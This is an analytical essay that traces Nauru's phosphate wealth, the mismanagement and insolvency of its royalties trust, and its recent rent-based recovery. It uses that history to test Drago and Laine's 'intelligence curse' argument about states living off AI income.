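# Nauru's phosphate boom and collapse as a warning for economies living off AI

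## Nauru's phosphate wealth, its collapse and its recovery

Nauru, officially Naoero in English since 2026, is a Pacific coral island of 21 square kilometres just south of the equator, with about 12,000 people. It grew rich by selling phosphate rock, which is used to make fertiliser, and by 2004 it had lost nearly all the money. Its history is relevant to artificial intelligence because of the "intelligence curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that those who earn their income from AI that replaces labour will lose their incentive to invest in people, much as governments living off oil or minerals often seem to.

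The terms of that argument come from the economics of natural resources. In 1967 the governments that ran Nauru agreed to pay A$11 for a ton of its phosphate, and estimated that about A$6 would remain after the costs of mining and of administering the island. That remainder is a rent, meaning income from controlling something scarce, above what is needed to keep it in use. Strictly, the rent was larger, because administering the island was not a cost of mining. A royalty is a payment to the owner of land or a resource for each unit extracted, and Nauruan landowners received one, in pence per ton, from the early years of mining. A rentier state lives mainly on rents, often paid from abroad, rather than on taxing its people's work. Nauru fitted that description before independence. In 1965 a United Nations mission found that phosphate paid for all public spending and that the inhabitants paid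 no taxes.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from resource income. Nauru's was the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust (the Trust), which took its legal form days before independence in 1968 and absorbed an older fund meant to support Nauruans once the phosphate ran out. The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to develop worse than comparable countries without them. Nauru is often cited as an example, although one country cannot establish a tendency and it is hard to say which countries are comparable. The economist Helen Hughes, in *From Riches to Rags* (2004), compared it with Tuvalu, which she judged to have managed its economy much better with extremely limited resources.

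### Mining under colonial rule

In 1899 Albert Ellis, a geologist in Sydney, became curious about an office doorstop that was thought to be petrified wood. It was high-grade phosphate ore from Nauru, then a German possession. Ellis sailed there in 1901 and, as Peter Dauvergne recounts in *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, found phosphate under four-fifths of the island. His company began mining in 1906, under a concession that ran to 2000. Workers from China and other Pacific islands scraped away the soil and dug the ore out from between columns of ancient coral, leaving the columns standing as a field of pinnacles.

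Australian troops took the island in 1914. In 1919 Australia, Britain and New Zealand vested the deposits in the British Phosphate Commissioners, a board with one member from each government. Their agreement obliged the board to supply farmers in the three countries first, at a price that covered mining, management, a contribution to the island's administration, and interest and repayment on capital. Because the price covered only these costs, the rent, meaning the phosphate's value above them, went to the farmers in the form of cheap fertiliser.

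The Nauruans received little of the phosphate's value. Their royalty rose from a halfpenny a ton in 1920 to eightpence in 1939, according to the history that the Government of Australia (1990) submitted to the International Court of Justice. Half of the eightpence was cash, a quarter went to public works and education, and a quarter was held in trust for the landowners. The full royalty came to 5.1 per cent of the export price. The Commissioners paid another 4.1 per cent towards administration, about half of which served Nauruans alone.

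The Second World War interrupted phosphate exports. Japan occupied Nauru in 1942 and deported 1,200 people to Truk, in what is now Micronesia, where more than 450 of them died. Exports resumed in 1947 and soon passed their prewar level.

Hughes writes that Australian farmers were still paying a third of the world price for phosphate in 1963. She negotiated for Nauru that year, unpaid, and credits the talks with raising the price to the world level, from about 10 shillings a ton to 30. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the export values and tonnages in Australia's pleading, which work out at about 48 shillings a ton in 1962–63 and 56 in 1964–65, a much smaller rise than the tripling she describes. The large gains for Nauruans seem to have come a little later, when the royalty rose to A$1.75 a ton in 1966 and A$4.50 in 1967. The change probably came through a series of negotiations over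 four years rather than a single settlement in 1963.

Nauru and Australia litigated over how much the low prices had cost Nauru. Nauru's lawyers put the loss between 1920 and 1965 at about 173 million Australian pounds, with interest. Consultants for the Australian government answered that phosphate is so expensive to ship that it has no single world price, and that farmers would have bought less at a higher price. They put the loss at 163 million pounds if demand did not respond to price, 59 million if each 1 per cent rise in price cut sales by half a per cent, and nothing if it cut sales by a full 1 per cent. The shipping argument has some force, but the demand argument is weaker, because phosphate that farmers declined to buy in 1950 would have stayed in the ground for Nauru to sell later, and the consultants gave that ore no value.

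### Independence and the price spike

As the end of the phosphate approached, Australia first proposed moving the Nauruans to an island off the Queensland coast. They declined and, under their head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, pressed for independence and control of the mine. In an agreement of November 1967, Nauru undertook to sell two million tons of phosphate a year to the three governments at A$11 a ton, adjusted each year by an index of Florida prices. It also agreed to buy the Commissioners' plant on the island, which cost A$21 million and which Nauru had paid off by April 1969. Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968, and a Nauruan corporation was due to take over management of the mine in mid-1970.

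Nauru later described the purchase of the plant as a forced payment for access to its own resources. The minutes support Australia on the narrow question of who suggested the purchase, since in June 1966 the Nauruan delegation proposed buying the equipment, which the three governments still wanted to keep. The Commissioners also gave up, without compensation, mining rights that had more than thirty years left.

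The mine's new owners kept its existing workforce. At independence the island had 6,186 inhabitants, of whom 3,065 were Nauruan and 482 European. Most of the others were Chinese and Pacific Islanders who had come to work the phosphate. In 1948, when Chinese miners struck over pay and conditions, the administration's forces shot two of them dead, and two more died of bayonet wounds in custody. Only 119 Nauruans worked for the Commissioners in mid-1968, compared with 474 in the administration. This division of labour lasted as long as the mine did. At the end of the 1990s, by Hughes's count, some 2,000 immigrants worked in phosphate, while the public service employed 1,600 people, mainly Nauruans.

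Then the price of phosphate rose fivefold in two years. The figures below are selected from Hughes's annual table. She estimated the value of Nauru's exports using benchmark prices collected by the International Monetary Fund, not Nauru's own accounts. The column in US dollars of the day is tonnage multiplied by price.

| Year | Exports (tonnes) | Price (US$ per tonne) | Value (US$ million, money of the day) | Value (A$ million, 2000 dollars) |
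|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,149,000 | 11.50 | 25 | 166 |
| 1973 | 2,300,000 | 13.75 | 32 | 119 |
| 1974 | 2,287,600 | 52.77 | 121 | 382 |
| 1975 | 1,533,500 | 68.00 | 104 | 316 |
| 1976 | 754,700 | 35.83 | 27 | 78 |
| 1980 | 2,086,700 | 46.71 | 97 | 210 |
| 1990 | 926,200 | 40.50 | 38 | 56 |
| 2001 | 249,700 | 41.84 | 10 | 19 |

The boom that made Nauru famous was very short. Export value nearly quadrupled in 1974. It held up in 1975 because the price kept rising while tonnage fell by a third. In 1976 both price and tonnage halved, and export value dropped by about three-quarters. *National Geographic* ran its article on "the World's Richest Nation" in September 1976. Later years were better, but tonnage returned to its early-1970s level only briefly, around 1980, and then declined overall.

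The same figures show that many accounts of Nauru repeat a mistake. Hughes wrote that the country had a GDP of $50,000 per head in 1975, second only to Saudi Arabia, but did not say which dollars she meant. They cannot be US dollars of 1975. Exports that year were worth about US$104 million, or roughly US$17,000 for each of the 6,186 people on the island in 1968, and less if the population had grown since. GDP covers more than exports, but the rest of the economy would have had to be about twice the size of the phosphate trade to make up the difference. In Australian dollars of the year 2000, the 1975 exports come to about A$51,000 a head, which is almost certainly the source of the number. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, repeats it beside a figure of $13,400 for 2024 without mentioning that the two are in different dollars. Nauru was very rich in 1975 by any measure, but the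 $50,000 figure is an inflation-adjusted estimate for one of two exceptional years and does not show what income the island could count on.

### The claim against Australia

The 1967 agreement did not settle who would restore the land that the Commissioners had mined. DeRoburt wanted the three governments to do it, but they replied that the new phosphate terms gave Nauru enough money to do it itself. In 1989 Nauru took Australia to the International Court of Justice, alleging that Australia had breached its duties as administrator of a United Nations trust territory. Australia objected that the independence settlement had closed the matter, and that Nauru was suing one government for the conduct of three. It also quoted DeRoburt's statement of December 1967 that phosphate revenue would "make it possible to solve this problem".

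The parties settled out of court in the early 1990s. Australia agreed to pay A$57 million and a further A$50 million over twenty years, and Britain and New Zealand contributed A$12 million each. A Nauruan commission of inquiry had estimated that restoring the 560 hectares mined before independence would cost about A$71 million. The settlement covers that, even after some discount for the slow instalments, but it is far less than Nauru claimed for decades of underpriced phosphate. Whether it was a pittance beside the damage, as Dauvergne calls it, therefore depends on what the money was for.

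### Decline and insolvency

By the 1990s, falling exports no longer covered the government spending that had grown during the boom. The government borrowed against its investments to keep spending. Bad purchases and mounting debt shrank the Trust from A$1.3 billion in 1990 to A$0.3 billion in 2004. The government fell behind on public servants' wages and could not always pay for shipments of fuel oil.

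As its phosphate ran short, Nauru began to sell things that only a state can issue. It had licensed around 400 foreign banks by the early 1990s, and their owners did not have to open a branch on the island, visit it or keep records. From the middle of the decade the government sold passports too. Hughes repeats a claim that $70 billion of Russian criminal money passed through Nauruan banks in 1998 alone, while Dauvergne puts the criminal profits for the whole decade at tens of billions. Both figures are very uncertain. Nauru itself earned only some millions of dollars a year in fees. If, as Hughes reports, it had sold little more than 1,000 passports by 2003 at $1,500 each, they can hardly have mattered to the budget.

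In December 2002 the United States Treasury named Nauru a "primary money laundering concern" under the Patriot Act and moved to cut Nauruan banks off from American banks. The following year, Nauru's president promised to end offshore banking. From 2005 the country required any bank it licensed to have a physical presence there, which ended the business.

By then the state was insolvent. It could not pay its public servants for Christmas 2003 until Australia sent A$1.2 million. In March 2004 the island lost its satellite link over unpaid subscription fees. In April the staff of Nauru House, the Melbourne tower that had been the showpiece of the country's investments, could take telephone calls but not make them, because nobody had paid the bill. In May the lender GE Capital began to seize mortgaged properties after Nauru failed to repay a loan of $236 million. Later that year the government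 agreed to let Australia manage its finances. In 2005 Nauru exported 8,000 tonnes of phosphate.

### New sources of income

Most accounts end about here. Hughes, writing in August 2004, expected conditions to worsen unless Nauru reduced its parliament to a local council, introduced an income tax and divided its remaining funds among families. Nauru largely ignored this advice, yet its income per head rose almost fivefold after 2007 and in 2020 crossed the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country, then US$12,535. Howes and Surandiran (2021), in *Nauru*, attribute the recovery to two sources of foreign money.

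The larger was the Regional Processing Centre, where Australia holds asylum seekers who have tried to reach it by boat. It first opened in 2001, closed some years later and reopened in 2012. Nauru's government estimated that the centre accounted, directly and indirectly, for 58 per cent of its revenue in 2019/20. That income barely depended on how many people were held there. The number of asylum seekers fell from 1,233 in 2014 to 211 by early 2020, but Australia kept the centre ready for future use under a contract worth A$29 million a month, and Nauru drew about A$150 million a year from it in fees and taxes. Dauvergne describes hunger strikes among the detainees, people sewing their lips together, and a riot in 2013 that destroyed much of the camp.

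Fishing was the other source of revenue. In 2010, eight Pacific countries whose waters supply about a quarter of the world's tuna agreed to license foreign vessels on common terms, so that fleets could no longer play one country off against another. Nauru's licence revenue, adjusted for inflation, rose from A$25 million in 2013/14 to A$73 million in 2019/20. Total government revenue rose almost tenfold in eight years, to A$269 million.

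Both kinds of income are rents, but unlike with phosphate, foreigners are paying for things that only a state can grant, namely permission to fish in Nauru's waters and a place to hold people outside Australia. Nauru has since grown more dependent on foreign income, which Howes (2026), in *Nauru's remarkable recent economic success*, reports rose from around 30 per cent of GDP in the late 2000s to more than 60 per cent. Over the same period jobs multiplied, and national income per person rose by 4.9 per cent a year between 2009 and 2024. Nauru has also started a second national fund, run jointly with donors, that is now as large as its economy.

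In 2025 Australia also agreed to pay Nauru to take several hundred non-citizens whom it could not send to any other country. Australia had released them after its High Court ruled indefinite immigration detention unlawful in 2023, and many had convictions for violent crimes. It paid A$408 million when the first arrived in October 2025, of which A$20 million went to the Nauruan government for set-up costs and A$388 million into a jointly managed trust fund. That payment was one and a half times Nauru's total government revenue in 2019/20. Up to A$70 million a year may follow, depending on how many people Australia transfers, for a possible total of A$2.5 billion over thirty years. The Lowy Institute concluded that Nauru had entered another cycle of dependence on an unsustainable industry.

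Nauru is also selling citizenship again, this time to pay for moving people and infrastructure away from the rising sea, as ABC News' *Nauru, the world's 3rd-smallest country, changes its name to Naoero* (2026) mentions in passing. The name change is complete. The Speaker certified the constitutional amendment on 13 May 2026, according to Islands Business' *Naoero returns*, and the government dropped a planned referendum on it. The United Nations now lists the country as Naoero, and WIPO (2026), the UN agency for intellectual property, changed the English short name in its standard in September.

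Howes calls the phosphate almost gone, which is true of the easily dug surface layer. Beneath that lies a secondary deposit of perhaps 20 million tonnes, nearly half as much as Nauru exported between 1968 and 2001. Around 2019 the mine was producing some 45,000 tonnes a year, a rate at which the deposit would last for more than four centuries. The remaining phosphate is harder to reach, though, and the wide profit margin that once paid for everything disappeared with the surface ore.

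## Why the phosphate money did not last

Nauru's leaders knew at independence that the phosphate would run out within a generation, and they prepared for it. Hughes, who advised them, recalls that they meant to follow Kuwait and put a large part of the income into long-term assets. Lack of foresight therefore explains little of what happened. In the comparison with AI income, Nauru's history most directly supports the claim that governments save windfalls badly. How far that claim applies to AI depends on what went wrong with a fund that had seemed well planned.

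### The design of the Trust

In January 1968, the Republic of Nauru's *Nauru Phosphate Royalties (Payment and Investment) Act 1968* fixed how much the mine had to pay into a series of funds for each ton it shipped. The Territory of Nauru's *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust Ordinance 1968*, from the same month, created the Trust to invest the money. By 1990 the Trust ran four funds, listed in the official Gazette (Republic of Nauru, 1990). The Long Term Investment Fund belonged to the whole community, and the Landowners' Royalty Trust Fund belonged to the owners of mined land. The other two paid for housing and for restoring the mined-out interior. The government kept what remained after the payments into the funds and the landowners' cash royalties.

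The ordinance restricted withdrawals from the two main funds. Nobody could take money out of the Long Term Investment Fund until an official notice declared the phosphate deposits substantially exhausted. Landowners had to wait until July 1995, and would then receive only the interest. The Trust could buy Australian government securities, hold fixed deposits, or invest "in such other manner as the Administrator in Council approves", which allowed almost any investment. It had to submit an investment plan every June, have its accounts audited and report each year in the Gazette. The ordinance did not mention borrowing, so the ban on withdrawals did not stop anyone from mortgaging the funds' assets.

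Four people ran the Trust. Australia's Governor-General appointed one, the Nauruan local council appointed two, and the Australian Administrator of the island appointed the fourth, who had to be an actuary or an experienced investor. This split control between two governments, but the split ended within a week of independence, when the Administrator's powers passed to Nauru's Cabinet. The ministers who had to find money for the budget now approved the Trust's investments and could remove the only member required to have financial expertise. Cabinet dismissed the man in that seat in April 1990 (Republic of Nauru, 1990).

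The payment rates show how much Nauru intended to save. All figures in the table are in Australian dollars, per ton until 1976 and per tonne afterwards. The last column gives the benchmark prices Hughes used, converted at each year's average exchange rate.

| Rates from | Long Term Investment | Landowners' trust | Restoring land | Housing | Total to the Trust | Phosphate price that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
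| July 1968 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.20 | about 10 |
| July 1974 | 9.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0.15 | 18.15 | about 37 |
| July 1978 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 3.25 | 0.50 | 10.25 | about 25 |
| July 1989 | 1.75 | 6.35 | 3.25 | 0.70 | 12.05 | about 52 |

In the boom year of 1974, Nauru raised its saving to about half the price of each tonne, more than the usual story of the island suggests. Then the price fell, and by early 1978 the payments the Act required, including royalties and funds outside the Trust, came to $25.60 a tonne, roughly the entire price of the phosphate. Parliament had to make a cut, and chose to reduce the contribution to the Long Term Investment Fund from $8.75 a tonne to $1.75. It never restored the old rate, even when prices recovered. The landowners' rate stayed the same and later rose. Landowners could work out what they would lose from a cut, but nobody in particular owned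 the community fund. By Hughes's tonnage figures, the lower rate had kept about A$175 million out of that fund by 2001, not counting investment returns.

### Where the money went

The Trust put much of the money it did receive into buildings. *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust v Astling and Sherman* (Donne 1991), a ruling by Nauru's chief justice, lists large property holdings in the United States, Britain, Australia, Fiji, Guam and the Philippines, as well as shares and loans. Hughes writes that the Trust paid grossly inflated prices in Melbourne, and that real estate firms there knew about the deals and chose not to warn the buyers. The properties earned far less than they could have and fell into disrepair.

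The best-documented single loss was to a fraud. Linpar, a new investment company in the Bahamas, proposed to buy "prime bank instruments", supposedly high-yielding notes from leading banks, and resell them at an immediate profit. The secret market in which these notes are said to trade does not exist. On 23 December 1991 the Trust sent Linpar the first of several payments totalling more than US$60 million. According to *The Powles affair*, the law firm Allens' own account, a senior partner in its London office had agreed to act as Linpar's escrow agent, holding the money until a deal was completed. He was concealing a gambling addiction and stealing from his clients. The money disappeared within two months, and the Trust took ten months to notice. The Trust recovered some of it, but Hughes writes that nobody ever established the total loss.

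The national airline probably cost more. Hughes cites an estimate that it lost $40 million to $80 million a year, but doesn't say in which years. Phosphate exports in the 1980s brought in roughly A$55 million to A$85 million a year before adjusting for inflation. The higher estimate would have used up nearly all of that income, so it can only apply to the worst years. Even at the lower estimate, the airline lost about as much every two years as the Trust sent to Linpar. The failed London musical that features in most accounts of Nauru cost about $3 million, a small sum by comparison.

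The government bore the airline's losses, but its debt passed them on to the Trust. A report summarised by SPREP, the Pacific's regional environment body, dates the trouble to about 1988, when phosphate revenue began to fall and neither the government nor the state mining company cut spending to match. Nauru instead drew on the Trust's reserves and on its own savings at the Bank of Nauru. It also borrowed more than A$200 million, according to the encyclopedia article *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust*, and consolidated the debt in a GE Capital loan on which it later defaulted. Because of the default, Nauru lost buildings that the 1968 ordinance had been meant to protect.

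Nauruans could see little of this as it happened. The Trust sometimes reported publicly, as in a March 1990 Gazette notice on its funds and investment policy, but Hughes found that the state's legally required accounts were years overdue. About 6,000 people had made plans for the payouts they expected in the mid-1990s, and some protested in 1993 while Pacific leaders were meeting on the island.

When the Supreme Court of Nauru decided *Amwano v Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust* in 2007, the landowners had received neither payment nor a final statement of what the Trust owed them for any year after June 2001. A draft statement for 2002 showed A$14.2 million of income to distribute. The trustees had signed the cheques, but to cover them they needed to sell properties in Hawaii and on the American mainland, and Cabinet never approved the mainland sale. The Trust argued in its defence that the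 government owed it money. The chief justice declared that the landowners were entitled to their statements, but thought it would be futile to order payment. A 2014 Act wound up the landowners' fund, according to the Land Portal database.

### How much Nauru lost

Published values of the Trust differ mainly because some count its assets and others subtract its debts. The usual peak, A$1.3 billion around 1990, is an estimate of assets. A peak of A$1.7 billion also circulates, but no accounts support it. The A$0.3 billion for 2004 also counts assets, and subtracting the GE Capital loan of $236 million leaves about A$64 million. That is close to the 60 million that RNZ (2005), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported as remaining. In 2007 a minister told parliament that the receivers were holding a similar amount, A$68.9 million. Hughes's estimate of at most $30 million covers the whole country's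 communal assets, so it may be lower because of other public debts. On any of these figures for what remained after debts, about 95 per cent of the peak value had gone.

The estimated peak of A$1.3 billion may be too high. Multiplying the rates in the Act by the tonnage exported gives total payments to the Trust of about A$350 million by 1990. To turn that into A$1.3 billion, the Trust would have needed returns of 11 or 12 per cent a year, about three points above Australian inflation. Balances from older funds and any voluntary deposits would lower the required return. Still, such returns are hard to reconcile with inflated purchase prices, or with the "few years of poor returns" that, according to Allens, led the managers to look for something better in 1991. The estimate probably overvalued the buildings or left out debts. If so, the Trust's actual loss between 1990 and 2004 was smaller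 than the apparent A$1 billion.

Hughes instead measures the loss against what Nauru could have had. She starts with the value of phosphate exports from 1968 to 2001, A$3.6 billion in 2000 dollars, and allows 30 per cent for production costs and 20 per cent for private and public consumption. She assumes the other half was put into long-term investments earning 7 per cent a year. She concludes that Nauru would have had more than $8 billion, or nearly $4 million for each family of five.

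The calculation takes half of each year's exports, compounds it from that year to 2001 and adds up the results:

Total = Σ ½ × exports in year *t* × (1 + *r*)^(2001 − *t*)

The yearly values in her table give A$8.62 billion at a return *r* of 7 per cent and A$3.44 billion at 3 per cent. The deposits alone come to A$1.78 billion. Her arithmetic is right, but she is wrong to call 7 per cent conservative. The export values are adjusted for inflation, so the return has to be 7 per cent above inflation every year for three decades, after fees and with no withdrawals. Nauru's second fund invests mainly for growth and has had good markets. Its return from its start to June 2024 was 8.7 per cent, apparently before inflation, according to the Nauru Trust Fund's *2024 Annual Report* (2024).

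The savings rate is also too high for the early years, which matter most because those deposits compound longest. Earnings from 1968 to 1975 produce 60 per cent of the A$8.62 billion. Under the 1967 agreement, only about A$6 of the A$11 price per ton remained after the costs of mining and administration. Saving half the price would have taken A$5.50 of that and left about 50 cents, less than the landowners' cash royalty alone. More than a third of that total comes from the six years before the price spike, when Nauru could not have saved at this rate.

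The 3 per cent version is a more useful benchmark, though still a demanding one. At that rate the fund would have held A$2.3 billion by 1990, in 2000 dollars. The Trust's reputed A$1.3 billion comes to about A$1.6 billion in the same dollars, which is what Nauru would have had if it had saved half its export earnings and earned nothing above inflation. That result was mediocre, or poor if the valuation was inflated, but a country of 10,000 people could have lived with it, and it became catastrophic only in the years after 1990.

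### Property, politics or colonial rule

Hughes traces the failure to communal ownership of the phosphate income. Nauruans had owned land, coconut palms, wells and even pieces of reef individually since before German rule, but colonial officials thought them incapable of managing money and put most of the income into common funds. Hughes concedes that some families would have wasted the money if they had received it directly, but argues that others would have invested it well, and that nobody could have mismanaged money on such a scale without a huge public fund.

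She is surely right about scale, since no swindler could have collected US$60 million from a few thousand households within months. The 1978 cut also supports her, because money with identifiable owners fared better in parliament than money without them. But the landowners' fund had identifiable owners too, and it collapsed with the others. Its beneficiaries had a legal claim to the money but no control over it. Dividing everything in 1968 would have given them control, but later generations would then have depended on how much their grandparents chose to save.

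Hughes also blames a political system too large for the island, with 18 members of parliament and six ministers for 11,000 people, and a seat in parliament as the main route to money. Her own comparison with Tuvalu undercuts this. Hughes and Gosarevski (2004) count about 300 voters per member in Nauru and 350 in Tuvalu, yet Tuvalu, her example of a well-run island, persuaded foreign donors to put their aid into a trust fund in 1987. The size of parliament cannot explain why one country protected its fund and the other did not. Hughes was also close to the events. She had helped with Nauru's early financial planning, including the building of Nauru House, and she dates the serious mistakes to the boom of the 1970s and later.

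The anthropologist Nancy Pollock, who worked for Nauru's commission of inquiry into the mined land in the 1980s, argues in *Nauru Phosphate History and the Resource Curse Narrative* (2014) that most of the gains went to foreign farmers and the mining agencies, and that Nauruan wealth was largely a myth. In 1921 Australian administrators began holding back part of the royalty in a trust fund, which they invested with little Nauruan involvement. Neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations could establish the true state of the accounts. When the United Nations pressed for figures, the Commissioners' representative answered that the details were confidential. By 1966 the cost of administering the island, paid out of phosphate revenue, had reached a fifth of the value of exports.

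Pollock's argument is persuasive for the years before 1968, though some of her figures contradict one another. Farmers in Australia and New Zealand bought phosphate at low prices, and the money they saved never reached a Nauruan fund, which is part of why so little was left. Her argument explains much less of what happened afterwards. She describes a new nation with a heavy debt and murky investments, but Nauru had paid for the mining plant by April 1969 and then sold more than 40 million tonnes of phosphate on its own account. Secretive bookkeeping in the 1950s does not explain why money went to the Bahamas in 1991, or why the payroll kept growing while exports shrank.

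One part of her argument does apply after independence. The Commissioners had kept Nauruans out of management, so the new state depended on outsiders for financial advice, and many of these advisers were incompetent or crooked. Hughes describes the same advisers and also blames Australian officials for neglecting education. Inexperience made Nauru an easy target in the 1970s. By the 1990s, its governments had been handling investments for more than twenty years, and the more immediate problem was that Cabinet both needed the money and controlled the Trust.

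### Two funds that have lasted

Kiribati, Nauru's nearest neighbour, is the best test of whether a communal fund must fail. Its Revenue Equalisation Reserve Fund also began with phosphate money and has lasted long after the phosphate ran out. Cross Kwansing (2026) reports in *Navigating the tides* that the fund reached A$1.74 billion in July 2026. The government has cut its yearly withdrawals from A$78 million to A$45 million, about 2.6 per cent of the fund, and may spend them only on projects that Cabinet approves, not on departments' running costs. Cross Kwansing is a minister in the government whose prudence she describes, but the large balance is still evidence against Hughes's general point, because the fund is communal and Kiribati's own Cabinet decides how to spend the withdrawals.

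Kiribati has also had less need to draw on its reserve fund. Fishing licences bring in more than A$210 million a year, and the IMF's *Kiribati* (2026) describes them as the government's main source of funds. Nauru in the 1990s had no comparable income to replace its phosphate, so it had to choose between cutting public jobs and borrowing against its savings.

Nauru's second fund tries to remove the temptation by sharing control. It was set up in November 2015 as an international organisation under Australian law. Nauru's finance minister chairs its committee, which includes the contributing governments, and no money leaves without the committee's decision. The Nauru Trust Fund's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), which measures the fund against a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds, describes an outside administrator, a professional investment manager, audited accounts on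 a public website and a ban on borrowing to invest. Nauru pays in each year under a formula based on its revenue. Withdrawals are to begin in the 2030s and, under the rules in the fund's *2019 Annual Report* (2020), must stay below the expected long-term return.

The 1968 ordinance also provided for an audit, an expert and a published report, but these safeguards failed because a single Cabinet came to control all of them. The ban on borrowing and the inclusion of members whom Nauru cannot dismiss are new. The fund has done well so far, growing from A$110.8 million in June 2019 to A$351 million five years later. It was a fifth of the size of Nauru's economy in 2016 and is now about the same size. *How Nauru's soverign wealth fund is building the nation* (2025), a report of the government's own account by the Pacific news agency PINA, puts the fund at A$420 million in August 2025, with more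 than three-quarters of the contributions coming from Nauru itself.

But withdrawals from the fund have not begun, and it has taken in money while fishing and the Regional Processing Centre filled the budget. The Trust also grew while its income was rising. The fund will face a harder test if foreign income falls. The IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2025) found the fund on course for its 2033 target but still advised Nauru to slow its spending. Shared control also depends on the partners staying. Taiwan contributed A$3 million in the year to June 2024, but the Nauru Trust Fund's *NTF Trust Fund Committee Meeting, 26 May 2025 Minutes* (2025) list its withdrawal as an agenda item. If Nauru and one of the remaining governments disagree over the rules, their agreement lets them settle the dispute only by consultation, not in court.

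## Does living on rents make a state neglect its people?

Nauru lost its capital because it saved poorly. The intelligence curse is a different failure, in which those who control the income no longer have a reason to spend it on anyone else. Nauru is a less obvious example of that, because its governments spent freely on Nauruans even while they used up the country's savings.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the argument in their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They say states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers and workers, and can threaten those in power, through elections or revolt. A government funded by taxes on work gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools, roads and courts.

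AGI would take away the financial reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine expect it to cost so much to build that a few AI companies, the states that host them and the suppliers of chips, robots and electricity will control it and collect the rents. Companies would replace their staff, and governments would tax the companies instead of the workers. Neither would earn a return on education, wages or support for the unemployed, so both would cut this spending. People with no money and no work to withhold could not then force a change. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a warning sign in where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

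The weakest step in the argument is from a lost incentive to actual cuts. By Drago and Laine's own account, governments also have a political reason to look after people, and AGI does not directly remove it. Their conclusion follows only if votes and protests stop influencing governments once nobody needs people as workers.

Drago and Laine accept that a state living on rents can avoid neglecting its people in two ways. One is to have institutions strong enough to hold the resource for the public. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. The other is to diversify the economy so that the state depends on people's work again, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. Drago and Laine expect less diversification with AI because, unlike oil, it does not run out.

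Drago and Laine discount a third route, in which rulers pay for welfare because they fear a revolt. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog use that fear to explain why most Gulf monarchies became generous. Drago and Laine answer that such rulers still have no economic reason to invest in people and could go back to repression at any time. They add that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would let a government detect an uprising early and defeat it. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

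### The evidence from oil and minerals

Drago and Laine take their most useful comparison from Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and both had the same ruler for decades. Sultan Qaboos expanded Oman's public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around President Teodoro Obiang kept the rents, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109. The comparison is imperfect because the mortality figures begin more than twenty years before the rent figures. Still, the gap between the two autocracies is so wide that rents alone cannot have determined how the governments treated their people.

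Oman's improvement continued for about four decades, which also counts against the objection that welfare won by threats is unstable. Oman's example doesn't address the point about surveillance and drones, which Sultan Qaboos's opponents did not face in anything like that form. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, overlooks Oman's improvement and lists it with Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe, because fewer than one in a hundred young children in Oman die.

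Drago and Laine's contrast between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in *The Intelligence Curse* is less helpful. Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show that institutions made the difference. The objection seems right, given Congo's long history of war. Unmined minerals also earn no rent, so the $24 trillion doesn't show how much the Congolese government had to spend.

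Some economists doubt that the resource curse exists. *The artefact of the Natural Resources Curse* (2019) compares countries by their average national income per head between 1960 and 2018. Neither Seychelles nor Gambia has important minerals, but Seychelles was nearly twenty times as rich. Japan and Nepal also have few resources, and Japan was about sixty times as rich. Countries with abundant resources vary just as much, from Liberia and Niger to Australia and Norway. These comparisons show that resources do not fix a country's income, but resources could still tend to lower it. A tendency can have many exceptions, and the paper chose its pairs for their contrast.

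A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That makes the resource curse more plausible as a danger to states with weak institutions than as a general law. If AI income worked the same way, established democracies would have much less to fear. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, however, because a state with AGI might not need human officials and soldiers. Every oil state has needed them, so evidence from oil states can't show whether Drago and Laine are right.

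### Nauru's voters and the public payroll

Testing the intelligence curse on Nauru means applying Drago and Laine's argument to a case that is not among their main examples. Other writers who compare AI with natural resources tend to choose oil states or argue in general terms. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the analogy to oppose concentrating AI in a few hands. Nauru does appear in a related debate about funds that pay mineral income out to citizens. Goenchi Mati's *Nauru's Citizen's Dividend*, a page on a campaign site, calls the island a cautionary tale for such funds and likens the payments to a basic income.

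Nauru meets the starting conditions better than most of the countries they did choose. Phosphate once paid for all of its public spending. In 2019/20 the Regional Processing Centre and fishing licences together supplied roughly 85 per cent of government revenue, a larger share than oil supplies in Saudi Arabia, though some of this came as taxes on the centre's activities. The state has also not needed Nauruans' labour to earn its rents, since migrants dug the phosphate and foreign fleets catch the tuna.

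Nauruans kept the vote, and governments kept spending on them. During the first boom, the state paid for many of them to study and receive medical treatment overseas, according to RNZ (2021). Howes and Surandiran write that most of the boom's public spending went on consumption and high public wages. The benefits were uneven because phosphate income depended on land ownership. Still, this was not the neglect that Drago and Laine predict. Voters had enough power to get a share of the income, but the accounts were years overdue, so they had little chance of protecting the capital behind it.

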